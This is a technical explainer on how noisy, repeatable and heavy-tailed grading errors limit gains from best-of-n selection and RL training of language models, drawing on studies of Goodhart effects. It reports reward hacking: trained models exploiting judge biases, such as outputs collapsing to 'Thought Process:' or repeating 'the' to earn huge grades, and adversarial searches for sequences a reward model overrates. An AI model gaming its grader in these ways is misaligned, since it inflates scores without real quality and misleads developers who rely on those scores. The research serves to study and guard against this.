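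When the reweighting is gentle, w is close to 1 + (U − average grade)/β, so the gain is close to Cov(U, V)/β. If grade and quality are jointly normal, this formula for the gain is exact at any strength of reweighting. If errors are independent of quality, Cov(U, V) equals σ_V², so a noisy grader and a perfect one produce the same true gain at the same β, but the noisy grader moves the system 1/λ times as far in nats. In the 2-nat example, a perfect grader with the same penalty would have produced the same 14-point rise in quality while moving the system only 1 nat. The noisy grader's extra nat came from changes that raised grades without improving quality.

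### Fresh noise and repeatable error

So far, each memo has had one fixed grade. In practice, a reviewer may grade the same memo differently when tired or feeling generous, and a training run collects grades on thousands of similar memos.

Suppose memos that state the costs first are 3 points better than others, and that a confident tone does nothing for quality but always earns 3 extra points from this reviewer. Training in effect compares the average grades of memos with and without each habit. With 100 memos of each sort, the standard error of the comparison is 1.9 points, so a 3-point difference is hard to tell from noise. With 10,000 of each, it is 0.19 points, so both differences are clear and the system learns both habits equally well.

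Fresh noise therefore slows training. At a reliability of 0.5, the variance of the grades is twice that of true quality, so training needs about twice as many graded memos to estimate a habit's value with the same precision. Repeatable error lowers the quality that training reaches, and further grading only reinforces the error.

Over a long run, ρ in the training formula therefore means the correlation between true quality and the repeatable part of the grade. If the reviewer's errors are all repeatable, the gain at 2 nats is 1.41σ_V however long the training lasts. If the errors are all redrawn at each grading, the gain at 2 nats approaches 2σ_V. In a best-of-n selection where each draft is graded once, the two kinds of error would reduce the gain equally.

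Repeatable error does harm in this way only if the system can also learn it. The system can learn errors tied to length, tone or a stock phrase because they carry over from one memo to the next. An error that depends on the exact wording of one memo would recur if someone graded that memo again, but the system may never write it again.

### One judge or many

The correlation between two reviewers' scores doesn't measure how much of their error is repeatable, because lasting personal tastes and passing moods lower it in the same way. For example, suppose that in each of two pools of reviewers, any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.5 and the consensus equals true quality. Lasting tastes could still account for 80% of the error variance in one pool and 20% in the other, with moods accounting for the rest.

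| | Mostly lasting tastes | Mostly passing moods |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviewers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of one reviewer with herself on another day | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Long-run gain at 2 nats if one reviewer grades everything | 1.49σ_V | 1.83σ_V |
| Long-run gain at 2 nats if each memo gets a reviewer drawn at random | 2.00σ_V | 2.00σ_V |

When one reviewer grades every memo, the system learns her tastes. The organisation can prevent this by drawing a reviewer at random for each memo, so that one reviewer's fondness for long introductions is offset by another's dislike of them and only the consensus remains. At a given level of agreement between reviewers, a reviewer who is more consistent with herself is worse to train on alone.

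A single language-model judge with a fixed prompt is like the reviewer with lasting tastes. Rotating among several judges helps only if their errors differ. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automated checking, cites a finding that nine leading judges together were worth only about two independent votes because their errors were so strongly correlated.

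Training picks up some, but not all, of a fixed judge's quirks. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, the judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase suggesting careful reasoning, and 94% of the trained system's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:".

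### Why noisy grades shrink the step in GRPO

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, the system writes a group of outputs for each request. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that output.

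Suppose a memo is 10 points better than the rest of a large group. With a perfect grader, the grades have a standard deviation of 9.7, so the memo's advantage is 10/9.7 = 1.03. With a reviewer of reliability 0.5, the memo's grade is still 10 points above the group's mean on average, but the standard deviation rises to 13.7 and the average advantage falls to 0.73. Dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the useful part of the step by a factor of ρ.

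For right-or-wrong rewards, Rad and colleagues describe the same effect using Youden's index, J, which is 1 minus the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin flip. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so right answers become more common when J is positive and less common when it is negative. Rad and colleagues compare this to natural selection, because whether each type of answer becomes more or less common depends on whether its reward is above or below the current average.

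Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, and that training takes roughly twice as many steps at a J of 0.5. By their equation, that figure holds when half the answers are right. If the checker makes each kind of mistake 25% of the time, so that J is 0.5, the step is a third as large as with a perfect checker once 90% of the answers are right. This ratio again equals ρ, the correlation between verdict and truth, which falls from 0.5 to 0.33 as the answers become more alike. They also show that the remaining error eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, if the checker ever rejects right answers, and to 1/t² if it never does. The delay therefore keeps growing, which matters when the training budget is limited.

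Multiplying all the rewards by a constant can't restore the lost speed, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this point about their noise correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The correction rescales and shifts each reward, which GRPO's normalization would cancel, so they apply it after that step.

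With a KL penalty, the smaller step can lead to a lasting loss. In the normal model, noise reduces the average advantage of a good memo to ρ times what it would be with clean grades, but the penalty stays the same. The system therefore settles at ρ times the gain it would have reached with clean grades, even if all the noise is fresh. A developer who knows ρ can recover the difference by multiplying the penalty by ρ.

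### Experiments with randomly flipped rewards

Most experiments on training with noisy rewards use tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code with unit tests, so researchers can corrupt the rewards during training and still measure true performance afterwards.

Some results suggest that reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of noise. Gupta and Joshi report a study that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% after clean training. When half the rewards were reversed, J was zero and the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But in the same study Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed. J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts slow learning at worst.

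Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems with three unit tests each, and evaluated it on 90 others. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for whole groups of outputs, choosing the groups afresh each time. Training without reversals gave a score of 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of that, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% and above, the score fell substantially.

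Reversing results for individual outputs appeared to do more harm than reversing the same share for whole groups. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 for reversed groups, 0.864 for reversed single outputs, and 0.854 for reversed single test results, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Some of these figures rest on only two runs. Plesner and colleagues explain that the grouping matters because reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it without changing its size. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one, or 80% of it at 10% noise.

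Reversing the rewards of single outputs also changes the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. If eight outputs are all correct, they have the same reward and rightly contribute nothing to training. Reversing all eight rewards leaves them equal, but reversing only one gives that output an advantage of −2.6, which pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer. GRPO magnifies the error because the group's standard deviation is small. The factor of ρ holds on average for large groups, and small groups add some noise.

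*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) found much larger losses from independent flips. Gupta and Joshi report that these ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They suggest the losses were partly due to the set-up, which had a fixed training length, a KL penalty and no limit on how far one update could change an output's probability. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. A fixed training length and a KL penalty are the two conditions under which a smaller step lowers the final result, so these losses don't contradict the theory.

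The share of wrong rewards also leaves out the kind of error, which can affect the result. Gupta and Joshi report, from experiments by Rad and colleagues, that at a J of 0.3 the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. Training with clean rewards reached 20.8.

### Experiments with errors that repeat

Random flips add new, independent noise each time an answer is graded. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that real checkers are mostly fixed programs that compare an answer with a stored key. If the key is wrong, the checker repeats the same errors every time it grades that problem.

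Earlier researchers had trained models on answer keys that were supposedly 100% wrong and reported only small drops in accuracy. Zhu and Kang rechecked one such key, a set of a model's own mistaken answers, and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. The model scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than when trained on correct answers, and no better than when rewarded only for putting the answer in the right format. Averaged over several tests, the drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When the keys were random numbers, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

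They found a similar loss with human mistakes. In a dataset for turning plain-language questions into database queries, they corrected 372 of 600 sample answers. Five models trained on the uncorrected answers were 5 to 12% less accurate than when trained on the corrected ones.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model often gave, but its results were more reassuring. With up to 30% of keys wrong, performance in most settings stayed close to that from training on correct keys. The measurements conflict less than the titles suggest, because training that loses 1.5 points at 10% noise could be called robust or damaged, depending on what the developer needs. The results also varied by model. Llama learned the wrong keys nearly as fast as the right ones, which suggests memorisation.

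An error that a system can trigger on every question is far more dangerous than a wrong key, which is repeatable but affects only one question. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems such as adding and subtracting three decimal numbers. They trained two models and altered an otherwise perfect checker in different ways.

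When the checker randomly rejected right answers or accepted wrong ones, at rates of 20% or 50%, training was slower but ended at a similar level. The same happened when it rejected right answers written in a certain format, because the models stopped using that format. When it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the models learned to give approximate answers. By about the 50th step, the checker was accepting nearly all wrong answers, so almost every output earned the full reward and the models stopped improving.

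Gupta and Joshi then made the checker accept any output that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but learning levelled off and final accuracy was 64%, compared with 86% for the unaltered checker. When the word was "python", the models began writing imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and final accuracy was 0.6%. They also report that the models did not exploit a word that worked only half the time, so making the error partly random was enough to prevent the models from learning it.

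Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A trigger word can be so rare at first that the checker looks almost perfect, but training then makes the word common. An organisation that measured its judge's accuracy on ordinary memos could miss such a flaw.

Language-model judges make both kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with clean grades, while training with a 4-billion-parameter judge gave only 0.704. Each figure comes from a single run, and the judges differed in both the amount and the pattern of their errors.

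Other results cast doubt on some of this evidence. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on a mathematics test from random rewards, compared with 29 from correct ones. A random reward has an accuracy of zero, so the formula predicts no gain. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test before, because when shown the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 55% of the problems word for word, compared with 4% for Llama. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. A high tolerance for noise may therefore partly reflect what those models already knew.

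### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) predates all of these and is the best-known measurement of the effects of prolonged optimisation. It tested how far a language model could be optimised against a reward model before true quality suffered. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold score, to stand in for true quality. They always labelled the answer with the higher gold score in a pair as the better one, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against each small reward model and tracked both scores.

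A trained reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so all its error is repeatable. With d = √KL, the gold scores followed two curves:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it with n up to 60,000, about 10 nats. It fitted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger reward models had smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and at a larger d.

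Gao and colleagues also prove the regressional Goodhart identity. When quality and error are independent and normal, the identity is the straight line with slope λ that breeders and personnel psychologists used. Gao and colleagues show that it holds approximately for error distributions of any shape, as long as quality is normal and the errors are small and bounded.

Because this slope is always positive, drawing more candidates or training harder must raise the average gold score along with the typical grade. In the normal model, β in the fitted curves would be zero, and the gold score would rise in proportion to d with a slope of up to 1.41ρσ_V. The observed gold scores fell, so either the errors had a different distribution, such as a heavy-tailed one, or they were related to quality.

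The small reward model's own score rose roughly in a straight line with d. Gao and colleagues interpret the amount by which α falls short of that line's slope as regressional Goodhart, and they attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. In extremal Goodhart, for example, a reward model might learn from its training data that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

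The reading is plausible but rests on thin evidence. The researchers could not find a satisfactory curve for the small models' own scores, which is the curve α is supposed to fall short of. They also note that causal Goodhart would look the same as regressional Goodhart in their data. And in reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model. If α measured regressional loss, a more accurate reward model should produce a steeper initial climb.

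The experiment also shows that √(2·KL) is an upper bound on the gain from real training, not a prediction of it. In theory, exponential reweighting gives slightly more improvement per nat of KL divergence than best-of-n sampling. But reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so much of the change in the policy had little to do with the reward. Adding a KL penalty only stopped training earlier, without raising the gold score at any given divergence.

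One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one a small reward model scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model also had errors, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold score and what people want.

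Later work with more objective gold scores has reproduced the rise and fall in some settings but not others. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model with GRPO against a fixed reward model for computer programs. The reward model's score kept rising while the score from running the programs fell by 90%. When they repeatedly refitted the reward model on real results for 10% of outputs, the score from running the programs ended about six times as high as with the fixed model. This fits a prediction by Gao and colleagues that updating the reward model during training would reduce the loss they attribute to β but not the loss they attribute to α.

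The gold score never fell in other experiments, such as the larger of the best-of-n tests by Reddy M and Karmakar. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which incomplete unit tests let some wrong programs pass. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. The model apparently did not learn a general way to exploit these errors, despite many opportunities.

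## When grading error has heavy tails

The formula for the true gain describes a grader by a single number, its accuracy, which depends mainly on ordinary outputs. But hard selection picks outputs with extreme grades, so two graders with the same accuracy can give very different results if one makes very large errors more often. If such errors are common enough, choosing among more drafts eventually lowers the true quality of the chosen draft, even when the errors are unrelated to quality.

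### Two routes to a very high grade

A memo can get a very high grade because it is excellent, because the grader made a large error in its favour, or through some of each. Suppose quality and error are independent, and the probability density of each, x points above average, falls off as exp(−x^c). A larger c gives a thinner tail. A normal distribution has c = 2, an exponential distribution has c = 1, and any c below 1 gives a heavy tail.

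The joint probability of v points of quality and x points of error is then proportional to exp(−(v^c + x^c)). The table compares two ways for a memo to score 10 points above average.

| c | 5 points of quality, 5 of error | No extra quality, 10 points of error | Likelier combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | exp(−50) | exp(−100) | The even split, by a factor of e^50 |
| 1 | exp(−10) | exp(−10) | Equally likely |
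| ½ | exp(−4.5) | exp(−3.2) | The single large error, by a factor of 3.7 |

With normal tails, two fairly large values are far more probable than one huge value. With c = ½, one huge value is more probable, increasingly so at higher grades. For a grade 100 points above average, one value of 100 is 63 times as likely as two values of 50. The order reverses at c = 1 because doubling x multiplies x^c by 2^c. Above c = 1, this more than doubles the exponent, so one large value is less probable than two values half its size.

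If quality and error are both normal, then whatever their spreads, a fraction λ of the extra grade comes from quality in the most likely combination of the two. The most likely quality therefore rises with the grade in a straight line, the relationship breeders and personnel psychologists used. With heavy tails, this relationship is no longer linear at high grades.

Heavy-tailed error does less damage when quality has an equally heavy tail. A very high grade is then as likely to come from extraordinary quality as from an extraordinary error, so average quality still rises with the grade. But when the error has the heavier tail, for example when quality is normal and the error has c = ½, nearly every memo with an extreme grade is an ordinary memo that the grader hugely overrated.

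### What a very high pass mark selects

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalized this picture as theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Two of the theorems describe how average quality changes as the pass mark t rises, when the selector keeps every output whose grade is at least t.

Average quality falls back to that of the whole pool if three conditions hold:

- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite average.
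- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large by itself.
- Quality has a sufficiently thinner tail than error. For some p greater than 1, t^p times the chance that quality exceeds t becomes negligible beside the chance that error exceeds t.

The proof compares how often memos of different quality pass. If the pass mark is t, a memo of quality v passes when its grading error is at least t − v. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for large x. At a pass mark of 10, a memo of quality 1 needs an error of 9 and a memo of quality 0 needs an error of 10, so the better memo is 1.37 times as likely to pass. At a pass mark of 100, it is only 1.03 times as likely. When the pass mark is high, slightly better and slightly worse memos therefore pass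 at almost the same rate, so the ordinary memos that pass are, on average, barely better than ordinary memos as a whole.

Exceptional memos don't raise the average much because, by the third condition, memos good enough to pass almost on merit alone are much rarer than errors of that size. Memos that combine fairly high quality with a fairly large error are also too rare to matter, because the error is subexponential.

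With thin-tailed error, by contrast, the average quality of what passes grows without limit as the pass mark rises. Thin-tailed here means that the chance of the error exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of it exceeding t, shrinks to zero as t grows. As before, quality must be independent of error and have a finite average. It must also have no upper limit, but its tail can be much thinner than the error's.

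To prove this, Kwa and colleagues pick any level of quality, say 3, and compare memos below 3 with memos above 4. To pass, a memo below 3 needs at least one more point of error than a memo above 4. As the pass mark rises, that extra point becomes so improbable that passing memos above 4 vastly outnumber passing memos below 3. For example, if error is normal with standard deviation 1 and the pass mark is 10, a memo of quality 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as a memo of quality 0. The same argument works for any level, so as the pass mark rises, the average quality of passing memos eventually exceeds every level.

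Exponential error falls between the two theorems, because each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out this case for quality with an upper limit. As the number of candidates grows, the selected candidate's quality approaches the maximum under normal error and returns to the average under heavy-tailed error. Under Laplace error, which has an exponential tail on each side, it levels off in between. Suppose half of all memos are sound, with quality 1, and the rest are unsound, with quality 0. If the probability of an error falls by a factor of e with each half point of its size, 88% of the memos at any grade above 1 are sound.

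By the same calculation, when quality is normal, error is Laplace and reliability is 0.5, selection can never raise average quality by more than 1.41σ_V. With normal error at the same reliability, best-of-64 already raises it by 1.66σ_V.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 candidates. They gave quality twice the spread of error, so the grader's accuracy was 0.89 wherever the error had a finite variance. With normal error, the selected candidate's quality kept rising as n grew. With log-normal or Student's t error, both heavy-tailed, it rose and then fell. The fall began at roughly 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six such combinations, and much later in the sixth. With Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, quality stayed near the average at every n.

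The fall in quality can come too late to matter in practice. Gui and colleagues simulated selection from up to 512 candidates, with errors drawn from Student's t distribution, whose tails get thinner as its degrees of freedom increase. Quality fell at every level of correlation they tried when the errors had 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality must eventually fall in theory, but it was still rising at 512 candidates, so a developer who samples 16 drafts can ignore a tail that thin.

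### How training can raise grades at almost no cost in KL divergence

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty does not limit the damage from heavy-tailed grading error, although developers often expect it to. If the original system's grades have a heavy tail, then for any target average grade and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some version of the system reaches that grade while staying within that divergence of the original.

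Their construction slightly increases the share of outputs with extremely high grades. Suppose the chance of a grade more than t points above average is 1/t² for large t. About one memo in a million then scores more than 1,000 points above average, and those memos average 2,000 points above. If training raises their share to one memo in 200, the average grade rises by 10 points. The divergence is only about 0.04 nats, because the other 199 memos come from almost the same distribution as before.

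The developer can get the same 10-point rise with less divergence by targeting memos graded more than a million points above average. If training raises their share to five in a million, the average grade rises by 10 points and the divergence is only about 0.00007 nats. If the grades were normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same rise would require a divergence of 50 nats.

Suppose a share P of outputs originally have grades above t. Raising that share to k/t adds at least about k points to the average grade, and the divergence is at most about (k/t) × ln(1/P). With a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. With a thin tail, limiting the divergence also limits the average grade.

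This last fact explains why quality doesn't rise along with the grade. If true quality has a thin tail, a tiny divergence can change its average only slightly. The average grade can therefore grow without limit while average quality barely changes. This result doesn't require error to be independent of quality. It also applies to language models because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the grade depends only on the finished text.

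For thin-tailed, independent error, Kwa and colleagues show that the quality of the best system under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided quality itself has no upper limit. A short argument for this uses the exponential rule from the training model, which multiplies each output's probability by exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because error is independent of quality, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of quality, while the first shifts more probability toward better outputs as β falls. The argument requires exp(X/β) to have a finite average at every β. Normal error meets this condition, but exponential error doesn't, even though it counts as thin-tailed under Kwa and colleagues' definition.

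The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad solutions exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty both the grade and the divergence would probably grow, which leaves room for quality to improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target. A system at that target can still raise its grade by making its most overrated outputs even more overrated, and it may give up quality elsewhere to keep the divergence from rising.

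The researchers produced the effect in a small experiment by training a 1-billion-parameter language model. A reward model's score served as true quality, and the grade was that score plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the language model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its outputs repeated the word a very large number of times and earned grades above a billion, even though the training program was adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. The researchers designed the error deliberately, and they note that limiting the rewards would have prevented this result.

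Best-of-n sampling can't exploit heavy tails with so little divergence, because it makes no output more than n times as probable. Raising memos from one in a million to one in 200 makes them 5,000 times as probable, which would take at least 5,000 drafts and a divergence of about 7.5 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related limit on how fast the winning grade can grow with n, for tails no heavier than exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, and concludes that best-of-n sampling avoids the severe form of the problem. This limits only the growth of the grade, and in the simulations by Kwa and colleagues, quality under best-of-n sampling still fell back towards average.

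### Useless, harmful and "catastrophic"

Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where selecting or training as hard as possible on the grade yields no more quality than ignoring the grade.

Selection that produces no gain is wasteful but hardly catastrophic. An organisation that picks an average memo from 10,000 drafts has wasted what it spent on the other 9,999, but it has done no worse than if it had asked for a single draft. As long as error is independent of quality, selection can't do worse on average than a single draft, because for any given error a better memo gets a higher grade and so is at least as likely to be picked.

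The word is easier to defend when the starting point is already unacceptable. Developers may rely on training to make a model honest or safe. If training leaves it no safer than before, and they release it because of its high grades, the consequences could be serious. Even so, the theorem describes a failure to improve, and any harm comes from what people do with the result.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further selection on the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They tell the two apart by the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring candidates, which is near zero in the weak case and negative in the strong one. "Harmful" here means worse than selecting less hard, so the result can still be better than with no selection.

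They show the useless case with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential error. Beyond a certain threshold, the correlation between goal and score among candidates that pass is exactly zero. The amount by which a passing candidate's score exceeds the threshold has the same distribution however large an error the candidate needed to pass, so good and bad candidates that pass have the same average score. When the goal and error are both normal, the correlation approaches zero as the threshold rises, but extremely slowly.

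Power-law error makes the correlation between grade and quality negative among the memos that pass. Suppose the probability density of an error x falls as 1/x⁴, so that errors above any large value average 1.5 times that value. With a pass mark of 20, a memo of quality 0 needs an error of at least 20, and such errors average 30, for an average grade of 30. A memo of quality 4 needs an error of at least 16, and such errors average 24, for an average grade of 28, so the worse memo has the higher average grade when both pass. As the pass mark rises further, the average quality of passing memos returns to that of the whole pool.

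When the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1, so harder selection makes the measure more accurate. In one case where the error had the heavier tail, harm appeared only around the top one in four million candidates.

These differences cast doubt on a rule of thumb that El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from their power-law results. The rule says that a measure that correlates at 0.9 with the goal shouldn't be used to select fewer than about half the candidates, and that even one that correlates at 0.99 shouldn't be used to select fewer than 14%. Following this rule would prevent a great deal of selection that works. Such a limit can't be set from the correlation alone, because the correlation contains no information about the tail.

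They also report a puzzling calculation for log-normal error, in which the goal improved, worsened and then improved again to a higher level than before. They warn that this numerical result may be unreliable. If the second improvement is real, it must be temporary, because log-normal error is subexponential, and the theorem by Kwa and colleagues implies that quality then returns to average.

If error depends on quality, selection can lower the goal without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes another such case, in which heavy-tailed error lowers the goal faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter.

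### A grader with a rare, large fault

A grader can cause this trouble even without a mathematically heavy tail. Suppose the organisation finds an automatic grader whose ordinary error is normal, with half the spread of true quality. Its accuracy is 1/√1.25 = 0.89, much better than a reviewer's 0.71. But one memo in 1,000, regardless of quality, contains some phrase that makes the grader add a spurious 10σ_V to the score.

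The spurious points add only 0.1 to a grade variance of 1.25, so accuracy falls from 0.89 to 0.86 and the formula predicts slightly smaller gains at every n. The table compares these predictions with the true gains.

| Drafts (n) | Chance that at least one gets spurious points | Gain predicted from ρ = 0.86 | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.79 | 1.22 |
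| 2,000 | 86% | 2.96 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.32 | 1.35 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 3.77 | 2.24 |

Ten points is about nine standard deviations of the ordinary grades, so a memo with the spurious points practically always beats one without them. If no memo in the batch has them, the gain is 0.89 × m(n), as with a sound grader. If exactly one memo has them, it wins, and its expected quality is average. If k > 1 memos have them, the one with the highest ordinary grade wins, because each gets the same 10 points, and the gain is 0.89 × m(k).

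With 1,000 drafts, for example, there is a 37% chance that no memo has the spurious points. The gain in that case is 2.90, which contributes 1.07 to the average. Batches with exactly one such memo contribute nothing, and batches with two or more contribute 0.16, so the average gain is about 1.22. The true gain peaks at 2.04 with around 140 drafts and falls to a low of 0.79 with around 2,500. An organisation that went from 100 drafts to 2,000 would pay 20 times as much and lose more than half its gain.

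The gain then recovers because the bonus has a fixed size. With 100,000 drafts, about 100 have the spurious points, and choosing among those is like choosing among 100 drafts with a sound grader. The organisation therefore has to generate 1,000 times as many drafts for the same quality. The fault has an equivalent effect on training under the exponential rule. At a β of 0.5, training reaches a gain of 2 with or without the fault, but the fault raises the divergence from 2.5 nats to 9.4, an increase of ln 1,000.

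Power-law error would prevent the recovery. Suppose each spurious bonus is at least 10 points and the chance that it exceeds x points is (10/x)². Among ten memos with a bonus, the largest bonus is typically about 39 points and the second largest about 25. This 14-point gap is much larger than any plausible difference in quality, so the memo with the largest bonus is selected almost regardless of merit. As the number of drafts n increases, the true gain tends towards zero, because the gap between the largest bonuses grows in proportion to √n while differences in quality grow only about as fast as √(ln n).

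Ordinary testing could easily miss the fault. If the organisation measured accuracy on 200 memos, it would have an 82% chance of seeing no spurious points, in which case it would estimate accuracy at about 0.89. With 1,000 memos, the chance would still be 37%. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this for best-of-n sampling. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of grades has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so no test on a limited pool of candidates can establish that selecting from a larger pool is safe.

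### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They had the models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions.

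They also used the Hill estimator, a standard check for power-law tails. It averages the logarithms of the ratios of the k largest values to the (k+1)th largest. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate settles at a stable value across a range of k, and that value shows how heavy the tail is. Starling's scores for the chat model's text looked roughly normal, and the Hill estimate didn't settle. The smaller model's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for what a language model writes.

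Sampling rarely finds the most extreme outputs, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly, using a method designed to find text that defeats a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's text. The chat model was so unlikely to produce this sequence that making it do so 1% of the time would take a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. With a heavy tail, a much smaller divergence could produce a much larger gain.

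These results are reassuring about the two models, but they are limited. A sample of 16,000 would probably miss a fault that affects one output in 100,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the reward, not of the error. A thin-tailed reward makes heavy-tailed error unlikely, as Kwa and colleagues argue, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring outputs are good. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold score fell in the experiment by Gao and colleagues because of errors related to quality, not heavy tails.

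Gui and colleagues checked more directly whether outputs with top scores were correct. They used public data in which 13 learned reward models scored 32 responses per prompt on five kinds of task, making 65 combinations of model and task. In six of these, all in code generation, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average response. One model, Eurus-RM-7B, was most accurate when choosing between two programs and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32.

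For three other reward models, choosing by score did worse than picking a program at random. One of them, a Starling model with 7 billion parameters, lost 16.5 points of accuracy when the number of candidates rose from one to 32. Error that is independent of quality can't make selection worse than random, however heavy its tail, so these failures show that the models' error depends on quality.

The same study found that the spread of scores alone was clearly a poor guide to when limiting the number of candidates would help. Gui and colleagues rated each measurement by the chance that it would rank a case where the limit helped above one where it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The correctness of top-scoring responses achieved 0.98 and ordinary ranking accuracy 0.97, but the spread of the upper scores achieved only 0.36. Cases where the limit helped were rare, so these figures are less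 certain than they look.

Gui and colleagues used four reward models to choose among up to 256 answers per mathematics problem. They found no statistically clear fall in accuracy when the models were given both question and answer. One model's accuracy did fall when it was given only the answers, but a change in how the researchers formatted its input may have contributed.

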